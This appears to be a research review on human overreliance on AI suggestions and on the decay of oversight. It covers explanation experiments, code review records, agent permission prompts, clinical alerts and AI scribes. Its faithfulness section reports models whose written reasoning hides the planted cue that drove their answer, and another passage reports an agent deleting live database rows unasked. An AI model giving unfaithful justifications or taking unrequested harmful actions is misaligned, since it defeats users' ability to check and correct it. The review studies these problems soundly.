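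## Experiments on giving the reviewer reasons

Higher stakes do little to help an author who has no way to tell whether "will" is right. A stated reason might help by directing the author to the pilot's results, or it might only make the edit sound more convincing. Researchers can distinguish these effects by counting how many good and how many bad suggestions people accept. If people given a reason accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones, the reason has helped them choose, but if they accept more of both, it may only have persuaded them.

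### Beer reviews and mazes

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Most saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw a reason for the answer. For the reviews, the reason was usually a few highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that a person had written. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so always following it would not have made them more accurate.

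On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlights. The highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern. But on book reviews, people who saw highlights did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less.

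*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reached a more hopeful conclusion. In its first experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the exit the AI chose, and the other half also saw its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

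In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted wrong exits less often. Following the path is much quicker than solving a large maze, but saves little effort in a small one. Writing the path out as directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than showing no reason. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

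The two studies are compatible because highlighted words show what influenced the AI but still leave people to read the whole review to check its answer, while the highlighted path gives them a quicker way to check. The researchers also made sure that every wrong path visibly crossed a wall, but the stated reason for a bad edit may not have such an obvious flaw.

### Reasons that people can check

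*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that a reason helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The paper compares this to colouring a network of points with only three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take a very long time, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

Fok and Weld applied this idea to 29 tests from earlier studies. In all five tests where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, people working with the AI did not do better. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. All 29 results seem to fit the idea, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already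 published.

The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one question and fail it on another. If an AI highlights "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted source, the reader can confirm where he was born. If it highlights praise for a film's special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

The clinic report's author might see any of three reasons for the change to "will":

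| Stated reason | What the author can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Improves clarity" | Whether the new sentence reads better | Whether it is true |
| "The source says 'will'" | The source's wording, after searching for it | Where the sentence is, or whether it exists |
| A link to the source sentence | The source's wording, within seconds | Whether the source is right |

The first reason might be true of most of the 40 edits, including the harmful one. The author can test the second, but in the earlier cost-benefit example a 60-second search took more time than it saved. Opening a link and reading a sentence would be worthwhile if it took eight seconds and caught as many errors as the search.

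A link makes it easier to show that an edit is bad than to prove that it is good. If the linked sentence is that waiting times "may" fall, the author can restore the original word. If it uses "will", the sentence might still come from a press release, or the next paragraph might mention that the pilot was small. Similarly, a path through a wall in the maze shows that the AI's route is wrong, but another route might lead to the same exit.

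### Explanations and sources

More recent experiments have tested reasons written by language models. Those described here used questions, puzzles and factual claims rather than suggested edits, so their percentages do not apply to the clinic report. An author reviewing an edit can also compare it with the old wording, which someone reading a chatbot's answer cannot do.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an AI's answer with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Each person saw all four formats, each with both right and wrong answers.

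| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw neither an explanation nor sources, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations alone raised acceptance of both, while sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points and of right answers by only 6.5, so the explanation undid most of the protection the sources gave against wrong answers.

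People clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. If sources affected only those who clicked, their acceptance of wrong answers must have fallen by about 36 points to produce the overall ten-point drop. That is possible, since 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source. But the sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, and fabricated or irrelevant ones would give less protection.

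A source can also reassure people just by being there. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people more confident even in wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that citations can sway doctors even when the citations don't support the AI's advice, although the study did not vary the citations experimentally and wrong advice was uncommon. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on ChatGPT's references only about 12% of the time, yet mostly rated their satisfaction with the chatbots above 4.

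An editor could print the source sentence next to the edit, so that reviewers don't have to click to see it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes research in which people used evidence more when the interface displayed it in place, for instance under a dropdown button. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked facts that an AI had extracted from documents. They worked faster with relevant passages than with the full document, at similar quality. An AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also made them faster, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate.

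Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated evidence from conclusions more carefully in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Groups of about 70 people judged sentences when shown different parts of its output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence.

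Without help, people correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With the search results and quotations, these figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase could have been due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts correctly judged 86% of the sentences the AI got right, but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it got wrong.

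For the clinic report, this favours showing the pilot's results without a sentence explaining why they justify "will". But the benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people after more practice, showing them the evidence no longer clearly helped. Showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence levels, made them less accurate than they were working alone.

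In the fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. An explanation is probably less dangerous when reviewers can see the evidence against it on the same screen.

### Displayed reasoning

Some AI models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people who cannot solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people:

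| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that showing people full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, while one-sided arguments raised both. They conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, which fits their results for one-sided arguments better than those for full reasoning.

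Showing arguments on both sides gave the best result, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. Jain and colleagues similarly showed people one argument for each verdict, which neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clearer benefit. They gave people ten logic questions from the law-school test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 raised acceptance of the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation picked the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in overall accuracy (72.5% with explanations, 48.5% without) was statistically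 significant.

The explanation may have helped because a reader can test each step against the question on the screen. On visual puzzles, where people had to match a description in words to a pattern of shapes, explanations did not improve accuracy. In one experiment, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

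Readers miss a skipped step in a chain of reasoning much more often than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI judgment each about a moral situation, with an explanation that in most cases contained a planted error. People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, 66.3% of those with invented details and 39.4% of those that skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. A reason for "will" that cites an improvement in waiting times but leaves out the size of the pilot would be the hardest kind to catch.

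### Expressed uncertainty

An AI can also display its confidence in an answer. In Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, displaying the probability of each answer lowered acceptance of right answers from 62.5% to 55.0%, while people found the right answer slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the probabilities may only have made people more suspicious of all the AI's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes similar research in which marking the words an AI had low confidence in reduced overreliance, but often took time and did not reliably help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

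Confidence scores could still help an author decide which edits to check first, if low-scoring edits were more likely to be wrong. But a model may give "will" a high score because it reads well, even with no information about the pilot, so the author needs to know what the score measures.

Tone can discourage checking even when the content stays the same. Park and colleagues wrote some explanations with hedges such as "may" and "perhaps", and others with phrases such as "without doubt". Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one reduced the odds of people reporting an error by about 39%, but hardly changed their agreement or trust. That figure includes responses to sound explanations, so people may have become less willing to object rather than worse at spotting flaws. Either way, an AI editor that states its reasons confidently could make authors less likely to question them.

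### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what led the model to its output. Researchers can't establish this by reading the reason, so they run experiments. Palod and colleagues cite two in which researchers planted a cause and checked whether the model mentioned it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then favoured "A" on new questions, but their explanations gave other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to questions for newer models that write out their reasoning. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%.

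Researchers can also cut a model's reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. None of these tests can prove that a reason is complete, because a model that mentions every planted hint may still leave out other influences.

An author could run a rough version of the first test by giving the editor the clinic report several times, with the confident-tone setting on for some runs and off for others. If "will" appears only when the setting is on, but the stated reason is always "matches the pilot data", the setting explains the edit better than the data does.

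People judge a reason's faithfulness poorly if they rely on how helpful it feels. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the first model had answered, but people said that 83.0% of these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the first model's own full reasoning.

An unfaithful reason can still be useful if the reviewer can check the claim it makes. Fok and Weld point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards, which may still be sound. Suppose the model changes "214 patients" to "241" and gives the reason "the results table has 241". The model may have produced the number in some other way, but the reviewer can still check the edit against the table.

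A faithful reason, however, may not show whether an edit is correct. Even if "Changed to sound more assertive" is the real reason the editor wrote "will", the author would still have to check the pilot's results. But they would know to check other edits made for the same reason. Faithfulness therefore matters more for deciding how far to trust the tool in future than for judging one edit whose reason the author can verify.

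### When to show no reason

Most of the 40 edits may need no reason. If the editor changes "the the clinic" to "the clinic", the author can judge the edit by comparing the old and new wording. Reading 39 unnecessary reasons at three seconds each would take about two minutes, and would get the author used to skimming before reaching the one that matters. The maze results support leaving out unnecessary reasons, since a highlighted path did not reduce overreliance when the maze was easy to solve.

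When people cannot judge a suggestion for themselves, leaving out the reasons can lead them to reject a correct one. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted fewer correct answers when the answers came without an explanation, and 28 of them wrote that they had rejected an answer because it lacked one. An author is unlikely to reject the removal of a repeated word for this reason, but might reject a correct change to a technical term.

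The editor also needs a way to decide which edits get a reason. If the model decides, it may treat a change from "may" to "will" as a matter of style and give no reason. It would be simpler to show the source sentence whenever an edit changes a number, a name, a negative or a word that expresses certainty. A program could find most of these edits with a word list, without judging whether they matter. It would flag some harmless edits, such as a change to the month of May, and miss an edit that only swapped the two sides of a comparison.

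## Records of review in everyday use

People in experiments usually know they are being studied, and most review AI output for no more than an hour or two. Software projects, companies and hospitals keep records of months or years of real work, which can show whether people's habits change as AI-suggested edits accumulate. But researchers rarely know which approvals in these records were mistakes, because nobody planted errors in the work.

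### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

GitHub records each review of a pull request as an approval, a request for changes or a comment without a verdict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period. Approvals rose from 30.1% of the early reviews to 36.8% of the late ones. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. The difference is larger between the first and last tenths of people's reviews:

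| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Even at the end, most reviews were not approvals, so these people weren't waving everything through.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. The agents may have earned more trust, a growing workload may have pushed reviewers towards approval, or reviewers may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. They favour habituation, mainly because comments fell by 22% as approvals rose and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most.

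Comments are a poor measure of inspection, though, since a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong has little to write. Suppose approvals never had line comments and other reviews averaged 1.40 throughout. The shift towards approval would then cut the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly the whole decline. If approvals had half as many comments as other reviews, the shift would explain about 40% of the decline.

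Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and the main agents were all updated during the study. They point out that approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, whereas an update reaches everyone at about the same time. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experience may also improve the code, if people learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

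In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved human-written code more often than AI code (37.8% against 30.7%). By June the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and by July the rate for AI code had risen to 41.7%, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient toward all code. They may have grown used to AI code, but the AI code may also have improved, or developers may have given agents the easier tasks and kept the harder ones.

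Bots or AI agents probably created some of the pull requests in Yu and colleagues' human group. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection of pull requests and removed 1,044 from their human group for this reason, leaving 5,574. Their original total of 6,618 matches the size of Yu and colleagues' human group, so the two samples were probably the same before the removal. Counting these pull requests as human would tend to hide a difference between human and AI code rather than create one.

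The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This wait includes time before anyone looks at the code, so the increase doesn't show that people spent longer reading it. If an agent opens a pull request at 6 p.m. and a reviewer approves it in ten seconds at 7:30 the next morning, the recorded wait is 13.5 hours. Longer waits could mean that reviewers had a backlog, or that agents opened more pull requests at night. Reviewers were not reliably more likely to approve pull requests that had waited longer. This is only weak evidence against the explanation that a heavy workload led people to approve more, because a busy person may hurry through new requests as well as old ones.

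The study shows that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not that they let more errors through. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, which might interrupt habituation. However, if the reviewers had good reason to trust the agents, rotation would waste useful experience.

### Pull requests with no visible reviewer

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, review only by AI tools for 22.7%, and some human participation for 15.9%.

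In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Little visible review seems to be normal in these projects, whoever wrote the code, so the figures above are weak evidence that people let AI code through because it came from an AI.

On AI-written pull requests, 25.9% of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Someone may give such an instruction after reading carefully or after glancing at an error message. Most of the other comments fell into a category that included both detailed criticism and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

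Under this measure, code counts as unreviewed if a maintainer reads every line and approves it without commenting. The 61.4% therefore includes both read and unread code, in unknown proportions.

When people discuss AI-generated code, they may discuss it more than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

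### A company with three times as much to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

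The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to each 100 pull requests' worth of work:

| Human review | Before: 100 pull requests | After: 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 39 | 65 |
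| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed review and quickly approved the extra work. This fits Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, in which busier teams check fewer drafts.

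Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so a missing human review may reflect a manager's decision rather than a reviewer's inattention.

Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, those it labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The labelled pull requests may have differed in difficulty, so AI authorship may not have caused the extra discussion.

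The company's records also make it plausible that a backlog caused the longer waits on GitHub. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise. That is somewhat reassuring, but a team reverts a change only if someone notices the problem. If 4% of changes are harmful and the team notices and reverts half of them, it reverts 2% of all changes. If the harmful share doubles to 8% but the team notices only a quarter of them because fewer people read the code, it still reverts 2%. He and colleagues therefore conclude only that there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

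### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code can show its user a plan before it starts a task and ask permission for single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the permission prompts. So users still read at least some of what the agent shows them. They can compare a plan with what they wanted, and they see far fewer plans than prompts. Anthropic says users may have to decide on dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work.

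The contrast with plans fits the company's view that approving prompts has become a habit, but people who read everything with equal care could produce the same figures if 39% of plans and 3% of commands were wrong for them. People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. They may want an extra step or a different approach, or have changed their minds, whereas few people care much how an agent lists the files in a folder.

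Many users have reduced the prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Sixty-two percent of users had turned off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off.

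The users who wrote these rules seem to have decided that the prompts weren't worth the interruption. Habituation is a poor explanation, because writing a rule takes deliberate effort. Skipping the prompts may be sensible for someone working on a disposable copy of a project, but it is riskier for someone who allows every Python command in order to run tests, because a Python program can also delete files.

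These rules make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that people still see. If rules mostly remove prompts for safe commands, the remaining prompts are riskier on average, and approving 97% of them is more worrying. But if most of the remaining prompts go to users with no rules, most of those prompts may still be routine.

Anthropic also tried to measure harm in real use. It had an AI model grade the agent's actions in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

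The share of flagged sessions that were harmful comes closer to measuring missed errors than an approval rate does, but it leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto mode ones, then harm rates of 6.3% and 2.4% among flagged sessions would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work. The experiment with a planted dangerous command is therefore better evidence that people approve things they should stop.

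### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals have studied repeated warnings for much longer than software companies have. Prescribing software warns clinicians when, for example, a new drug could interact with one the patient already takes. A clinician who overrides the warning goes ahead with the prescription, which is more like approving a permission prompt than accepting an edit.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite alert override rates between 49% and 96%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) found that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023, and 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions. Many overrides may have been correct, because allergy records can be out of date. If a patient has since taken the drug without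 trouble, the clinician has good reason to ignore the alert.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for high override rates. Clinicians might have too much information to deal with at once, or they might respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and screening, and 326,000 drug alerts, all of which went to 112 clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013.

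Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30% drop in the acceptance rate for each additional reminder. The rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the months, which is evidence against habituation.

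But ignoring reminders could also cause the repetition. If a clinician dismisses a reminder about an overdue vaccine, it may come back at the next visit. A clinician who ignores many reminders for other reasons would then receive more reminders, including more repeats. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

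Newer records show similarly mixed results. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) looked at warnings that a patient's genes could affect their response to a painkiller. Clinicians overrode between 34% and 40% of these warnings each year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. Each additional alert did make an override more likely, but the software also sent alerts for refills, so clinicians may have overridden some because they knew the patient had tolerated the drug before.

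*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a hospital's system stopped 96.9% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 0.99% of those that triggered only a reminder. The hospital reserved stronger alerts for more serious problems, and mandatory alerts may have left prescribers little choice, so the figures don't show how carefully anyone read the alerts.

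Ignoring the weakest alerts may do little harm. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) found that removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what physicians prescribed. In its survey, 55% of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts unread. If an alert never changes a decision, removing it does no harm and leaves physicians fewer to click through.

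### Drafts that clinicians edit

AI scribes are closer to AI editors. They listen to a consultation and draft a note, which the clinician must approve. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, studied 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish health-care company. If the clinicians were becoming complacent, they should have edited the drafts less over time, but they didn't:

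| | First two months of use | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median editing time, for notes with edits | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Notes with no recorded edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |

The exact share of unedited notes is uncertain, because the study's totals imply about 37% overall. The stability is still striking, but the system may have encouraged it, since clinicians could not transfer a note to the medical record without a mandatory review period and managers could monitor how much they edited. Clinicians also had about five hours of training, so their habits may have settled before the records began. Some of the authors work for the company that sells the scribe, but an outside researcher did the statistical analysis.

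The unedited notes are the hardest to interpret because a clinician may have accepted the note as it stood, corrected it later in the medical record, or discarded it and written another. Sanmark and colleagues had no data on which of these happened, so their figures can't show how many unchecked notes reached patients' records.

Clinicians differ greatly in how much they edit AI-written notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. Style or specialty may explain some of that gap, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat doctors.

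Clinicians seem to correct more than style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) examined 200 visits and found that most edits concerned medical facts, such as symptoms, medication and diagnoses. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), clinicians edited the assessment and treatment plan most heavily, which is sensible because an error there could directly affect a patient's care.

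In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), 20 emergency doctors added a median of 50 words to each AI-drafted note and deleted a median of zero. The drafts may have left things out but contained few false statements, or the doctors may have been better at remembering missing details than at spotting errors.

Reviewing a draft can take as much time as the AI saves. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, found no significant difference between the time emergency clinicians spent editing AI notes and the time they spent editing their own. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), clinicians used the AI's draft for 58% of messages. They wrote these replies faster but spent longer reading before they acted, so they saved little time overall. The longer reading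 time suggests that they checked the drafts, but the record would look the same if a clinician had the message open and was distracted.

Use of these drafts also varies between hospitals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafted replies and needed to edit nearly all the ones they used before sending them. Few studies follow the same clinicians for long, and *For the record* notes that studies rarely measure how much work the editing takes.

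### Attention, correctness and undiscovered errors

More detailed logs could reveal some cases of careless review. If someone approves a 500-line change two seconds after opening it, they can't have read it on that screen. But keeping it open for 20 minutes doesn't prove that they read it, since they may have been doing something else.

Researchers could test whether review is getting worse by having experts check random samples of edits that people approved early and late, without knowing which period each edit came from. If the harmful share of approved edits rose from 2% to 4%, they would need about 1,100 edits from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They would also need to check rejected edits, because the harmful share could rise if the tool made more errors, even if reviewers were as careful as before.

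The experts would miss some harmful edits too. To estimate how many, two people can check the same edits independently. Suppose one finds 20 harmful edits, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second person found half of the harmful edits that the first person found. If the second person's 15 are also half of all the harmful edits, there are 30 in total. Together the two people found 25, so about five remain.

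This method assumes that the errors one person finds are no easier for the other to find than the errors that person misses. Silent errors violate that assumption. If the sample also contained 30 changes like the one from "may" to "will", and neither person had the pilot's results, both would miss all 30 and the estimate would still be five.

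## Interviews, surveys and case reports

Usage records show which edits people approved, but not what they were thinking. To find out, researchers can interview or survey them, or study failures that someone later had to explain in court or in public. Both approaches rely on people's own accounts, and people don't always notice when they have stopped checking.

### Why people say they skip checks

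Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI: four undergraduates, four graduate students and four professionals. They asked each person about times they had accepted or acted on AI output without evaluating it carefully, and what had led them to do so.

People said they checked less when little was at stake or time was short. One said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality". Another wouldn't use AI output directly for high-value work but accepted it more readily when the stakes were low. This roughly fits the cost-benefit rule, since time for checking is harder to spare under a deadline and a missed error does less harm when the stakes are low. A third person checked at first but stopped after deciding that the AI was "doing a good job", which sounds more like learned trust.

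People differed in whether they knew they weren't checking. One knew, thought they should check, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". A third noticed only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". A reminder to check might help the second person, but probably not the first, who already knew they should.

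People can also stay active without evaluating anything. One student described long exchanges in which they mostly wrote "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". In Duma and colleagues' records, a quarter of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool. These are good reasons not to treat messages or comments as evidence of careful review.

The interviewers asked for examples of careless acceptance, so the answers can't show how common it is. They also cover only lapses that people later noticed. An author who accepted the suggested "will" and never heard about it again would have nothing to report.

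### Claims of careful checking

Surveys reach more people, but respondents decide for themselves what counts as checking. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a quarter of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, but no one observed whether they did.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how reliable such answers are, because the researchers recorded what the 36 programmers did and also asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly they had checked each task. Programmers who generally rated themselves high didn't spend significantly longer on the tasks or run the code significantly more often than those who rated themselves low. But when a programmer gave a higher rating than they usually did, they tended to have spent longer and run the code more, although both relationships were weak.

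The ratings also averaged higher on tasks where programmers caught the silent defect (4.14) than on tasks where they missed it (3.49). Part of that gap may exist because finding the defect made programmers feel they had been thorough.

Two authors might both rate their checking of the clinic report at 4, one because they read all 40 edits and the other because they went back to the pilot's results. Only the second could have caught "will". So a person's account of when they check more or less than usual is probably better evidence than a comparison between people, such as *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*'s comparison of experienced developers with beginners. With only 36 programmers, though, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship between people's ratings and their behaviour.

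The programmers' confidence was a worse guide to how well they did than their thoroughness. In the second round, after seeing their first results, they fixed nearly twice as many silent defects, but their average confidence on those tasks changed little, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Admissions of carelessness are easier to believe than claims of diligence, because people have little to gain by inventing their own lapses. In the survey described earlier, 55% of physicians said they had dismissed alerts without reading them. The true share may be higher, because some people won't admit doing this and others won't have noticed.

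### What developers write about review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied public posts after finding GitHub records inconclusive. In their data, the share of merged AI-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the human-written rate of about 14% by early 2026. Yu and colleagues had found that reviewers became more approving during 2025. These findings are compatible, because a larger share of pull requests can get a review while reviewers approve more readily.

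AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. In 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code.

To find out what might be causing such patterns, the researchers collected 38,709 Reddit threads and web articles. They paired their web searches to avoid favouring one side, for example searching for articles on how AI is changing code review and on why review hasn't fundamentally changed. An AI model removed documents that weren't really about code review, and the researchers randomly sampled 3,100 of the remaining documents written in 2025 and 2026.

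AI models then attached short labels to passages in the sample, each with a supporting quotation. One model had instructions to read neutrally, one to look for ways AI might weaken review, and one for ways AI might strengthen it. This produced 4,838 distinct labels. The researchers used these labels to build, largely by hand, a causal model of 26 factors and 67 links between them.

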